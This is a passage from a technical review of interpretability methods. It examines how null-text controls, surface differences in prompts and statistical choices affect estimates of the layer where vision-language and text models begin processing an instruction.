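| Caption | "A red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross." | length, position, a link to the picture | mention of the objects, no request |
| Wrong instruction | "Focus on the size of each object in the image." | everything except one word | a task of its own |

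The last control is the closest to the color prompt, but it also includes the instruction to look at "each object", so comparing the two can't show any change that this phrase causes. A comparison with an empty prompt would include that change, but also the effects of length, position and wording.

Some of these controls have already caused problems. Ovcharov's random text probably triggered a reaction to gibberish, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte's question about France was in one of the pairs with the largest changes at the final token. Song and colleagues' probe performed at chance with the captions, but it would have done so whatever effect the captions had on the image tokens.

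### Relevant, unrelated and wrong text before an image

Liu and colleagues put several kinds of text before an image and used the image tokens' value vectors in LLaVA-OneVision 7B to measure how useful those tokens became.

They tested these vectors on three tasks. RefCOCO provides a phrase describing an object, and they selected the patches whose value vectors best matched the phrase, then scored the overlap with the correct region. The SPair-71K task is to match corresponding points in two pictures, such as the same ear on two cats. The BDD-10K task is to divide driving scenes into regions by type of object.

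The relevant text was a caption for RefCOCO, the object's class name for SPair-71K, and a sentence giving the time of day and road type for BDD-10K.

| Text before the image | RefCOCO | SPair-71K | City street by day | Highway at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Unrelated | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong class or domain | not tested | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

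Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the text, rather than the mere addition of text, improves the representation. This is convincing for the night scenes, where the relevant sentence raised the score by 4.8 points and the unrelated one changed it by only 0.2. The other three gains are 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as large as the losses the unrelated text caused on the same tasks (0.3 to 0.8). The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs for these scores.

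The order is the same in every column, though, with relevant text first, then no text, unrelated text and wrong text. If chance alone determined the order, four columns would agree like this about once in 3,500 tries. So the pattern is probably real, but it may depend on the particular unrelated sentence, because every column uses the same one.

Liu and colleagues call that sentence a random string, but it is a caption for a different picture, one of a table with croissants, honey and tea. It has 25 words, while the sentences about driving scenes have 11 or 13 and a class name usually has one or two. Liu and colleagues don't mention matching the lengths, so the small losses could come from length, from the false description, or from having any text before the image.

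Comparing the right text with the wrong one avoids most of this problem, because one class name replaces another and an 11-word sentence is swapped with a 13-word one. The differences between right and wrong text are also larger, at 1.6 points for SPair-71K, 1.9 for the day scenes and 6.1 for the night scenes. The wrong instruction is the best control in this experiment, although this comparison can't separate the benefit of the right text from the harm of the wrong one.

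The results don't provide an onset layer. The scores without text for RefCOCO and SPair-71K are the best from any of the model's 112 sets of value vectors (four in each of 28 layers). If Liu and colleagues kept the same set for the runs with text, they gave the runs without text an advantage, and the true gains are larger. If they chose the best set again each time, the scores may come from different layers.

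None of the texts sets a task, either. They describe the picture, so the experiment shows that image tokens can use information from earlier text, but not that they prepare for an instruction.

### Matching a null text in length and probability

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, constructed their null texts much more carefully, for text-only models. They wanted to know whether a model represents a task in the same way when it receives an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") and when it receives worked examples (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago). They looked for the attention heads that carry the task:

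1. Run the model on prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Give the model an uninformative prompt that ends in the same kind of question, such as "Egypt".
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer, "Cairo", rises.
4. Do this for every head, and select the 20 heads with the largest rise across tasks.
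5. Add up the average outputs of these 20 heads. The sum is called a *function vector*. Add it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network, and check whether the model now performs the task without an instruction.

The second step needs a null text, meaning one that sets no task. This is easy to make from worked examples by shuffling the answers, so that Japan is paired with Santiago and Chile with Tokyo. Shuffling keeps every word of the prompt and removes only the correct pairing. It doesn't work for the words of an instruction, because "city country capital map its to a" still reveals the task. Davidson and colleagues therefore made three other kinds of null text for each instruction.

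The first kind of stand-in is a sequence of tokens to which the model assigns about the same probability as the real instruction. The procedure builds it one token at a time. At each position, it looks up the log-probability of the real token, given the real instruction up to that point. It then picks at random from the tokens whose log-probability, given the new text so far, is within 0.1 of that value. For example, a real token with a probability of 0.0001 allows replacements with probabilities between about 0.00009 and 0.00011. If no token qualifies, the procedure widens the margin by another 0.1. The text ends when it has as many tokens as the instruction.

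Matching an instruction's probability token by token produces gibberish. For "Spanish equivalent for this English term", one such text was "peach atmospheric resistance higher notice environmental". This is probably because a sensible word at the start of an instruction has a low probability, and far more odd tokens than sensible ones share that probability. Two texts can therefore have the same token probabilities but differ in fluency.

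The second kind comes from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Davidson and colleagues cut about 65,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from the beginnings of entries and computed the total log-probability of each. For a given instruction, they started with passages that had exactly as many tokens. If there were fewer than 100, they allowed a difference of one token, then two, and so on. They then chose the passages closest to the instruction in log-probability. The passages are fluent but often stop mid-sentence, as in "The adult cattle egret".

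The third kind is an instruction for a different task, chosen by the same rule. The procedure excludes instructions for the same task but not for similar ones. One of the null texts for "Select the word that is not a noun" was "Find the odd one out among these words", which is nearly the same request when the list has only one word that is not a noun.

### What changed when the null text changed

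Davidson and colleagues ran each of 12 models on about 50 tasks in six conditions, pairing each of the three kinds of null text with either short instructions (up to 16 tokens) or longer ones. They report that the selected heads hardly differed between conditions, so they averaged over all six. They show the overlap in diagrams but don't quantify it, and they used one random seed.

Whether the model learned the task from an instruction or from worked examples mattered much more. The 20 heads selected for instructions and the 20 selected for examples had only seven in common in the two Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and four in the two Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. The instruction vectors did capture the tasks, since in the best models they raised accuracy without an instruction from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. Adding both the instruction and example vectors usually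 worked better than adding either one alone, although in some models adding one of them twice worked about as well.

It is encouraging that the null text made so little difference, but the method is less sensitive to it than a distance would be. The score of a head is

P(correct answer | null text, head replaced) − P(correct answer | null text).

Both terms use the same null text, so its effect on the correct answer's probability partly cancels. Choosing the top 20 heads reduces its influence further, because a head's score can change a lot without the head leaving the list. The distance between the hidden states under an instruction and under a null text involves neither cancellation nor selection, so any peculiarity of the null text directly affects the result.

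The heads selected with the three kinds of text were similar, but Davidson and colleagues point out that an instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, unlike gibberish or a Wikipedia passage. Comparing the color prompt with "The committee met on Tuesday" therefore measures the effect of having a task at all plus the effect of having this particular task, while comparing it with "Focus on the size" measures mainly the second. The two effects could begin at different layers, so researchers have to decide which one they mean by the onset of the task.

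They also switched controls midway. They found the important heads with null texts as long as the instructions, but tested the vectors on prompts with nothing in place of the instruction. They give this mismatch as one reason the instruction vectors performed worse than the vectors from examples.

### Repeating a text until it is as long as an image

In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to match the length of a text to that of an image. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve a programming problem with either recursion (a function that calls itself) or iteration (a loop), and put a picture of a simple colored shape before the request. Claude and GPT never used recursion without a picture, but always did when the picture was a red heart and the prompt told them to look at it.

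To test whether the words "red heart" would have the same effect, Tartaglini and colleagues replaced the picture with a caption such as "An image of a red heart". A caption takes up far fewer tokens than a picture, so they repeated it until it filled the same number of tokens, or nearly. In the running example, with 256 image tokens and one token per word, this would take about 43 copies.

The captions had little effect. Across the shapes and colors, the correlation between a picture's effect and its caption's effect was −0.05 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT and 0.31 for Gemini. The null images, which were pictures of random noise and photographs of animals, did not move Claude or GPT toward recursion and moved Gemini slightly away from it.

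Repetition equalizes the token count but can introduce other differences. A word repeated many times can become an attention sink, as described earlier. Equal token counts also don't guarantee equal position indices. In Qwen2.5-VL, 256 image tokens in a square grid use 16 indices, while 256 text tokens use 256, so whatever follows the repeated caption would start 240 places later than it would after the image. Adding a condition with a single copy of the caption would show whether the repetition itself matters.

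Another of their tests shows that repetition can fail badly as a null text. They filled the picture's space with the word "recursive" and asked the models to choose the method they preferred. All three used recursion every time. The repeated word contained no request, but the models treated it as one, so repeating "color" fifty times would hardly be a neutral way to lengthen a prompt.

### When filler changes the answers

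Repeating the actual question can also change the results. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gave models the whole prompt twice and found better results in 47 of 70 tests and worse results in none. Every token in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy, which gives early words access to later ones despite the causal mask. Repeating an instruction before an image would likewise let the image tokens attend to a second copy that was processed with access to the whole instruction.

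Counting looks safer, though it raised accuracy in one study. *Think Fast* (2026) appended the numbers from 1 up to as many as 1,000 to text-only problems and found practically no effect on accuracy, while repeating the question helped some models moderately. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that 50 counting tokens between question and answer raised the accuracy of Kimi K2 on one arithmetic task from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Filler before the question did not help. That study also put filler into the worked examples before each question, which may have taught the model to use it.

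The choice of token also matters. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), periods and line breaks improved a small model's answers to multiple-choice questions. But more than 64 visible padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in every model except one Llama model, which has no padding token and used its end-of-text token instead.

All these studies measured answers from text-only input, so none of them establishes that counting is neutral at the image tokens.

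*Layer by Layer* (2025) replaces each token of an ordinary text, with probability p, with a random one from the vocabulary, which is a useful way to control how much of the text is random. At p = 0.1 most of the text survives and at p = 1 none of it does, but the number of tokens stays the same. A researcher could use this to see whether the image tokens are affected gradually as the text loses meaning or only when it is complete gibberish. The tokens should go into the model directly, because turning them into text and tokenizing it again can change their number.

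### Why no text is neutral

The main objection to all these controls is that a model is always doing something. Without an instruction, it may fall back on a task common in its training, such as describing the picture. An odd text may itself trigger activity. In either case, the control measures something other than the absence of a task.

There is good evidence that text-only models have default tasks. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models short inputs without any topic. GPT-OSS produced programming content in 27 percent of cases and mathematics in 25 percent. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek often wrote about religion. The same seemingly empty control would therefore set a different default task in each model family. The accuracies that Davidson and colleagues report without an instruction are also consistent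 with default tasks. From "Q: Egypt A:" alone, the models can only guess what to do, yet across all tasks they gave the intended answer in 7 to 18 percent of cases.

No published study appears to have tested which task a vision-language model performs by default. If the model describes the picture by default, that would be a particular problem for the running example, because describing the picture involves both color and shape. If the color prompt then raised the color component only slightly above its level without text, the reason could be that color was already prominent.

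The objection applies differently to the image tokens and the final prompt token. Most models learn with the image first, so the image tokens normally have no instruction before them. Putting an unrelated sentence there is unusual, which might explain why the sentence about croissants lowered all four scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment. At the final prompt token, however, a prompt without a request is unusual, and the model still has to start some kind of reply.

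Researchers first ran into this problem when measuring a text-only model's bias toward certain answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) replaced the input with texts that should favor no answer, such as "N/A", and treated any remaining preference as bias to correct. But *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that "N/A" favored the positive label in sentiment tasks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a different failure in tasks with two texts. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model predicts that one follows from the other.

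How neutral a text is also depends on the subject. When Fei and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J random English words and asked whether they were hateful or neutral, it favored neither label. With random words from the dataset of tweets, it put the probability of "hate" at 0.95. Random words from image captions could similarly describe objects, even in a nonsensical order.

*Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) shows that supposedly meaningless texts can differ widely in how well the phrase "It is about" would follow them. On a scale from 0 to 1, "This is an example sentence." scored 0.9996, "123abc" scored 0.0267 and a row of slashes scored 0.0008.

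Brain imaging has had the same difficulty for decades. Many studies subtract activity during rest from activity during a task. Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, found that activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, was substantially higher during rest than during several other baseline conditions. Subtracting rest can therefore make an active region look inactive. Newman, Twieg and Carpenter (2001), in *Baseline conditions and subtractive logic in neuroimaging*, found that the activation measured for one language task depended on whether the baseline was rest, listening for tones or passive listening. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* still warns that rest is an uncontrolled state and recommends control conditions that share as much as possible with the task.

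### Using several texts and reporting the range

Since no single text is neutral, researchers usually use several. *Calibrate Before Use* averaged over three, and Fei and colleagues averaged over 20 random texts, each as long as a typical input. Averaging makes sense for correcting a bias, because the texts' peculiarities partly cancel out. For an instruction contrast, it's better to report the range too, because the average doesn't show how much the results vary from text to text.

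Averaging also changes the distance. If t is the hidden state under the task prompt, n(k) is the state under null text k, and n̄ is the mean of those null states, then

average of ‖t − n(k)‖² = ‖t − n̄‖² + average of ‖n(k) − n̄‖².

Suppose the squared distance from the task state to the null states is 10 on average, and the null states have an average squared distance of 4 from their own mean. The squared distance from the task state to that mean is then 6. Both 6 and 10 are correct, but comparing the task with the mean gives a smaller effect than comparing it with each null text in turn. The 4 is equally informative because it measures how far apart prompts can be when none of them sets a task under study.

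A simple test compares the task prompt with K null texts by computing the average distance of each of the K + 1 texts from the other K. If the task prompt were no different in kind from the null texts, it would have the largest average distance with probability 1/(K + 1). With five null texts this probability is 17 percent, so ranking first is only weak evidence that the task prompt differs. Lowering the probability to 5 percent requires 19 null texts.

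Liu and colleagues' scores show why the range is useful, even with only two or three alternatives per column. For the night scenes, the relevant text scored 68.2, far above the range of 62.1 to 63.4 for the alternatives without relevant text. For the day scenes, the relevant text scored 70.4 and the alternatives ranged from 68.5 to 69.7, so the gain over the best alternative (0.7 points) was smaller than the spread among the alternatives (1.2 points). The gain was also smaller than the spread on SPair-71K. On RefCOCO, the gain of 0.5 was about as large as the spread of 0.4.

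The null texts should also be of different kinds. Twenty Wikipedia passages may give similar results because they are all fluent statements, and their narrow range would then not show how the model reacts to a list of numbers or a question. It is best to report the range for each kind separately, with texts that contain no request in one group and requests for other tasks in another. If the color prompt's results differ from those of the first group but not the second, the image tokens may be responding to any request, whatever it asks for.

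## How do surface differences move the onset layer, and how can the estimate be corrected?

The onset layer is the point where a curve reaches a threshold, so anything that raises or lowers the curve can move the onset. Surface differences usually make the task appear to start earlier than it does, but the direction of the error depends on the measure.

| Measure | Usual effect of a surface difference on the onset |
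|---|---|
| Distance between the hidden states under two prompts | earlier, unless the surface difference partly cancels the effect of the task |
| Probe for which instruction the model received | much earlier, often the first layer |
| Probe for a property such as an object's color | earlier or later |
| Patching, counting every changed answer | earlier |
| Patching, counting only switches to the other prompt's answer | later |

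### An invented example with a distance threshold

Suppose that the normalized squared distance between two matched prompts is 0.001 at layer 1 and 0.5 at layer 28, and that it grows by the same ratio from each layer to the next:

D(ℓ) = 0.001 · 500^((ℓ − 1)/27).

The ratio is about 1.26. With a threshold of 0.05, the onset is layer 18.

Suppose that one prompt also has extra words, which move the hidden state as far as the task does at every layer, but in a perpendicular direction. Squared distances in perpendicular directions add, so the measured distance is 2·D(ℓ), which reaches the 0.05 threshold at layer 15. The task seems to start three layers earlier, although its effect hasn't changed. The table also shows two other thresholds and a case in which the extra words contribute 0.02 at every layer.

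| Threshold | Task alone | With a surface shift as large as the task's | With a constant surface distance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | layer 8 | layer 5 | layer 1 |
| 0.05 | layer 18 | layer 15 | layer 16 |
| 0.2 | layer 25 | layer 22 | layer 24 |

The threshold affects the onset layer more than the surface difference does here, since changing the threshold moves the onset for the task alone by 17 layers. The constant surface distance distorts the estimate most when the threshold is low.

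If a surface difference multiplies the distance by k, and the distance grows by a ratio g per layer, the onset comes about ln k / ln g layers earlier. This shift is larger when the curve is flatter, so doubling the distance moves the onset by about one layer at g = 2, three layers at g = 1.26 and seven layers at g = 1.1.

Whether the two shifts are at right angles also matters. If t is the shift from the task and s is the shift from the extra words, the squared distance is ‖t‖² + ‖s‖² + 2t·s. If the shifts are equal in length and the angle between them is more than 120 degrees, the total distance is smaller than the distance from the task alone, which delays the onset.

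Distances between real image tokens can be similar to those at the top of the invented curve. Abhinandan and colleagues placed two different questions before the same picture and compared its image tokens. The cosine similarity fell with depth to 0.825 at the last layer, which is a normalized squared distance of 0.35 for states of equal norm. The two questions also differed in wording, so an onset estimated from their curve would mix both effects.

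*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It compares 17 text-only models with and without a system prompt, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 when the tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another in both runs. In OLMo-2 7B, an average of 69 percent of layers fell below the paper's threshold of 0.95. The average was 55 percent with a threshold of 0.90 and 82 percent with a threshold of 0.99.

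They justify the 0.95 threshold by comparing data collected under identical prompts, where CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They put the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but it is only about 16 below. The bigger problem is that identical prompts don't differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't measure how much wording alone lowers CKA. If a layer's CKA falls below 0.95, the added text has changed its representations, but the task set by that text may not be the cause.

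### Probes that recognize the prompt

A probe can identify which instruction a model received from traces of the wording alone. Usama and Chang trained probes to classify system prompts into five categories, including persona and safety. Accuracy was above 85 percent at every layer of the 14 models they probed, compared with 21 percent by chance, so nearly any rule for finding the onset layer would return the first layer.

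They take this to mean that the models encode the category at every layer. But the data combined 19 prompts with 100 queries, and they don't mention keeping any prompt out of the training data. A probe that had learned to recognize each of the 19 prompts by its words would do equally well.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes on held-out wordings in the text-only Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers. The signal carried over to new wordings at layers 24 and 32, but at the lower layers it was specific to the wording. At layer 12, the average AUROC for one wording was 0.233, so the probe usually ranked the two instructions in the wrong order.

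The same study also probed for a property that depended on two facts in the prompt in combination, much like the "A means color" prompts described earlier. The probe was at chance at layers 8 and 16 (0.474 and 0.496) and reached 0.984 at layer 28.

These results come closest to showing the onset layer with and without surface controls in the same model. No published study appears to report both layers for a vision-language model.

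A probe's onset layer also depends on the baseline its accuracy must exceed. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes on a text-only model with 70 billion parameters to predict which prompts would lead to an unusual type of response. Accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onward.

| What the probe has to beat | First layer where it does |
|---|---|
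| its shuffled-label baseline | 4 |
| all 200 runs with shuffled labels | 16 |
| a probe on a small model that never gave such responses (0.72) | about 20 |

The last baseline is the most informative because it measures how much any competent reader could predict from the prompt. Shuffled labels are a weaker control because, as *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) explains, shuffling leaves the hidden states unchanged and removes only their relationship to the labels. If all color prompts are long and all shape prompts are short, that relationship includes length, so a probe that detects only length will still outperform the shuffled-label baseline.

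A text-only baseline helps with this problem. The onset should be the first layer where the probe beats that baseline, not the first where it beats chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) attributes its probes' above-chance accuracy in the first layers to surface wording, and relies on their margin over simple text classifiers in later layers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* found such a margin at most layers in three models.

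### Probes for a property of the picture

With a probe for an object's color, the onset might be the first layer at which the probe does better under the color prompt than under the shape prompt. Surface differences can then act in either direction:

- If the researchers train the probe under one prompt and test it under the other, a shift caused by length can lower its accuracy although the colors are as distinct as before. This looks like an early effect of the task.
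- If the prompt names an object's color, the mention alone may strengthen that color and bring the onset forward.
- If extra words make the states more variable under the color prompt, they can hide a real improvement and delay the onset.

A ceiling effect can also delay the measured onset. In pictures of simple colored shapes, a probe may decode the color almost perfectly under both prompts, so the task cannot measurably improve its accuracy. A continuous measure, such as how far the state extends along the direction for red, avoids this problem.

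### Patching gives different layers for different directions

Patching a whole hidden state transfers the surface difference along with the task. If this disrupts the run, some answers change for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting every change then puts the onset at an early layer, while counting only switches to the other prompt's answer puts it at a late one.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed layer estimates for vision-language models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They recolored pictures of familiar objects and asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?", each six words long. They kept only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, for example with "blue" and "red". They then moved the final token's hidden state from one run to the other and recorded the first layer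 at which this changed half of the answers. A second set of pictures violated common sense in other ways, such as a snowplow clearing sand.

| Model | Layers | Recolored objects: state from "here" / from "usually" | Other pictures: the same two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 36 | 24 / 28 | 25 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28 | 18 / 21 | 18 / 20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 32 | 12 / 31 | 16 / 16 |
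| PaliGemma 2 3B | 26 | 13 / 25 | 16 / 24 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 42 | 31 / 40 | 31 / 38 |

The onset can shift by as much as 19 layers depending on which run supplies the state, even with the same pictures, prompts and threshold. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the picture by default and need additional processing to answer from memory.

Another possible reason is that the "usually" answer takes a smaller push to change, since the models gave it for only 18 to 56 percent of the recolored pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because a score that expresses the push as a share of the difference between the two runs also rose earlier in that direction.

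In LLaVA-NeXT, the 19-layer gap disappeared with the second set, which had only 21 usable pictures for this model. Both sets used prompt pairs of equal length, so length didn't cause the change.

Lietzow and colleagues also kept the question the same and changed only the picture. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting at 52 to 76 percent of the network's depth, the same ranges as for the two questions. So wording can't be the only reason for the late location, but the location also isn't specific to instructions. These may be the layers in which information that determines the answer reaches the final token.

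In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where an instruction to use or ignore the image takes effect. Their prompts were "Consider only the image to answer the question" and "Ignore the image to answer the question", each followed by the same question. In six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, they patched the attention output at the last token and searched for a continuous band of layers whose replacement changed the decision, with a threshold of 0.85. The band was always in the middle to upper layers, and the widest ran from layer 10 to layer 21 in Qwen3.5 4B.

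The image came first, so these bands describe the final token and not the image tokens. The instructions differ in length by one word, which probably matters little.

Fine-tuning is a greater concern. The original models followed both instructions on only 14.7 percent of examples on average, too few for patching, so Li and colleagues first trained them on 1,136 examples with these instructions. They don't report using other wordings, so the models may have learned to tell two particular sentences apart. But a direction learned at these layers raised the original models' score to 37.7 percent without any instruction, while random directions lowered it to 5.9 percent, which supports a broader interpretation.

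### The patched token also determines the layer

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, patched two different tokens in text-only Llama models, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word. For example, both prompts list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asks for the glyph and the other for the fruit. Patching the differing word changed the answer in the early layers but not after a certain layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the final token had no effect before that layer and began to work soon after it.

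They define the onset as the break in the first curve. To find it, they fit two constant levels with one jump between them, placing the jump where it minimizes the squared error. This method needs no threshold, but it always returns a layer, even if the curve declines gradually without a real break.

As a control, they patched words of equal length in an earlier part of the prompt, and no answers changed at any layer. Those words are the same in both prompts and come before the instruction, so the patch replaced each hidden state with an identical copy. The control therefore checks the code but can't detect an effect of position or length.

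The relevant tokens can also differ between experiments on vision-language models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared runs with different pictures in nine models. Patching the text tokens changed 0 to 2 percent of answers, and patching the image tokens produced most of the full effect. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found two routes for visual information, and the dominant one depended on the task and data.

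### When image tokens settle

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, found that image tokens stabilize early in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models, so a late onset at those tokens would be surprising. After a short adjustment, three measures stayed within a narrow range: the entropy of the image tokens, their intrinsic dimension (roughly, how many directions they vary in) and the angle between one layer's update and the next. When the researchers replaced image tokens with versions from much earlier layers, the captions kept nearly the same meaning.

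Suharitdamrong et al. (2026) got nearly the opposite result with CKA in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. In a small model they trained themselves, image tokens changed most in the later layers.

The studies differ in both their models and their measures. If all the image tokens exchanged places, their entropy would stay the same while CKA would fall. Updates can also be large even when the angle between them is constant. Neither result gives an onset for the task, because both studies compare image tokens between layers rather than between instructions. Image tokens can have stable entropy while their states under two questions move further apart.

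In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) asked which layers need to process image tokens individually. Working inward from both ends of the network, they replaced the results of these computations with averages until accuracy fell by more than a chosen tolerance. As the tolerance rose from 1 to 10 percent, the replaceable layers of Qwen2.5-VL 3B spread toward a sensitive band at about layers 14 to 21.

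The boundary of that band is also an estimate that depends on a threshold. It is noisy at strict thresholds because they chose the layers using 100 examples per benchmark, so one more error exceeds a 1 percent tolerance.

### Building a null distribution from wordings of the same task

Researchers can correct a distance curve by reusing the wordings from a paraphrase control and computing the distance between every pair of prompts at every layer. The distances between prompts with the same task form the null distribution.

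The same-task pairs need the same spread of length differences as the pairs with different tasks. For example, the pair of the shape prompt and the long color prompt should be compared with the pair of the color prompt and the long color prompt, because both pairs differ in length by nine words. Same-task pairs that differ by only one word would make the null distances too small and leave the estimated onset too early.

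The simplest correction is to subtract the average same-task distance from the average different-task distance at each layer. In the invented example, the different-task distance is 2·D(ℓ) and the same-task distance is D(ℓ), so the onset returns to layer 18. This works as long as the effects of wording are unrelated to the task. In early layers both averages are small, so the difference can be mostly noise or negative.

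Researchers can also test whether different-task distances are larger than same-task distances. This shows the first layer where the data can distinguish the task from wording, so more data moves the onset earlier. In the example, different-task distances are twice as large at every layer, so with enough wordings the test would be significant at layer 1, although the task's effect reaches 0.05 only at layer 18. Subtraction estimates where the effect reaches a certain size, and more data makes this estimate more precise without systematically moving it. It makes sense to report both.

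*Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same logic to a model's outputs by testing whether a targeted change to a prompt affects them more than a baseline change does.

### Shuffling task labels across wordings

A permutation test avoids assumptions about how the distances vary. Researchers shuffle the task labels across the wordings, recompute the gap between different-task and same-task distances, and repeat this B times. If b of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, then

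p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

*LAYERSCOPE* (2026) uses this formula with 1,000 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/1001.

All pictures shown under one wording must keep the same label. Otherwise the test treats 1,000 pictures under two prompts as 1,000 independent comparisons of the tasks, and almost any difference between the prompts becomes significant. The number of wordings therefore sets the smallest possible p-value. With three wordings per task, there are only 10 distinct ways to divide the six prompts into two equal groups, so p can't fall below 0.10. With four per task the minimum is 1/35, or 0.029, and with five it is 1/126, or 0.008.

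If the prompts come in matched pairs, such as one sentence template with "color" or "shape" in the slot, the shuffle should only swap labels within a pair. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/16 with five pairs and 1/32 with six, so at least six templates are needed to reach the usual 5 percent level.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) states that such tests require the data to be exchangeable if there is no real effect. If the color wordings have about 10 tokens and the shape wordings about 15, their labels also indicate length, so they are not exchangeable even if the task has no effect. Shuffling labels only among wordings of equal length solves this, if both tasks have wordings of that length.

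### Testing many layers

Testing each layer at the 5 percent level can place the onset too early, because a single false alarm in an early layer is enough to set the estimate. If the task begins at layer 18 and the 17 layers before it gave independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 58 percent. The real figure is lower because neighboring layers share most of their content. For the same reason, requiring two consecutive layers to pass the test helps less than it seems to.

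*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) solves a similar problem. It compares two models at all pairs of layers and reports the highest similarity. To estimate how high that maximum would be by chance, it applies each shuffle to every layer at once and takes the maximum again.

To find the onset layer, researchers can divide each layer's different-task distance by its same-task distance, as described earlier, and record the largest ratio across layers in each shuffle. The onset is the first layer whose ratio in the unshuffled data exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5 percent and accounts for the similarity of neighboring layers.

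*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant layers, and reports the fraction of layers with an effect. A few false positives hardly change that fraction, whereas a single one can make an onset estimate wrong. The study has good reason not to report just one layer, because two related contrasts peaked at different layers in all 13 of its text-only models.

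### Putting an interval on the layer

The onset layer should be reported with an interval. Researchers can compute one by repeatedly resampling the wordings with replacement, recomputing the whole corrected curve, and recording the onset layer. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the recorded layers. Resampling only the pictures would make the interval far too narrow, because every sample would contain the same few wordings.

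Resampling can draw the same wording twice, which pairs a wording with itself at a distance of zero. With five wordings per task, these pairs are a fifth of the same-task pairs on average and make the null distances too small, so researchers should leave them out. To compare two onsets, such as those with and without a control, researchers should compute both from each resample, as *Compared to What?* does for its targeted and baseline changes.

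The interval is wider when the curve is flatter. If the corrected distance in the invented example is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the onset lies between layers 17 and 20. On a curve that grows by only 5 percent per layer, the same uncertainty would cover about eight layers on each side.

The precision of onset estimates differed between two text-only studies. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that the attention sink in one model appeared at block 7 for 28 of 30 prompts at 64 tokens and for all 30 at both 256 and 1,024 tokens, so length hardly affected the onset. In another model, GLM-Z1, the onset layer varied between prompts.

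*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) looked for the layer with the best probe for each of three concepts in three models. In all nine cases, the AUROC at that layer was within 0.006 of the AUROC at the layer used in the main experiments, and their intervals overlapped, so the exact position of the maximum means little.

### Matching or regression on length

When prompts differ in length, researchers can match them or estimate the effect of length and remove it. A simple regression over all pairs of prompts i and j, fitted separately at each layer, is

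d(i, j) = a + b·|n(i) − n(j)| + c·z(i, j),

where d is the squared distance, n is the number of tokens, and z is 1 if the two prompts set different tasks and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c estimates the effect of the task at equal length.

This fails when each task has its own prompt length. Suppose every color prompt has 10 tokens and every shape prompt has 14. Same-task pairs then differ by 0 tokens and different-task pairs by 4. If their average distances are 0.02 and 0.06, we learn only that 4b + c = 0.04. Length could explain the whole difference (b = 0.01, c = 0) or none of it (b = 0, c = 0.04). Adding more pictures, or more prompts with the same two lengths, doesn't separate b from c.

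A partial overlap is better, but it still makes the estimate of c less precise. A correlation of 0.95 between the length difference and z makes the standard error of c about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

The regression also assumes that each additional token has the same effect, which the earlier calculations with attention sinks and position codes make doubtful. In addition, pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Ten prompts give 45 pairs, but ordinary standard errors treat them as 45 independent observations, so a permutation test over prompts is safer.

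Another approach is to predict each entry of the hidden state from prompt length and subtract the prediction. If one task has longer prompts, this also removes part of the task's effect, so the estimated onset is too late.

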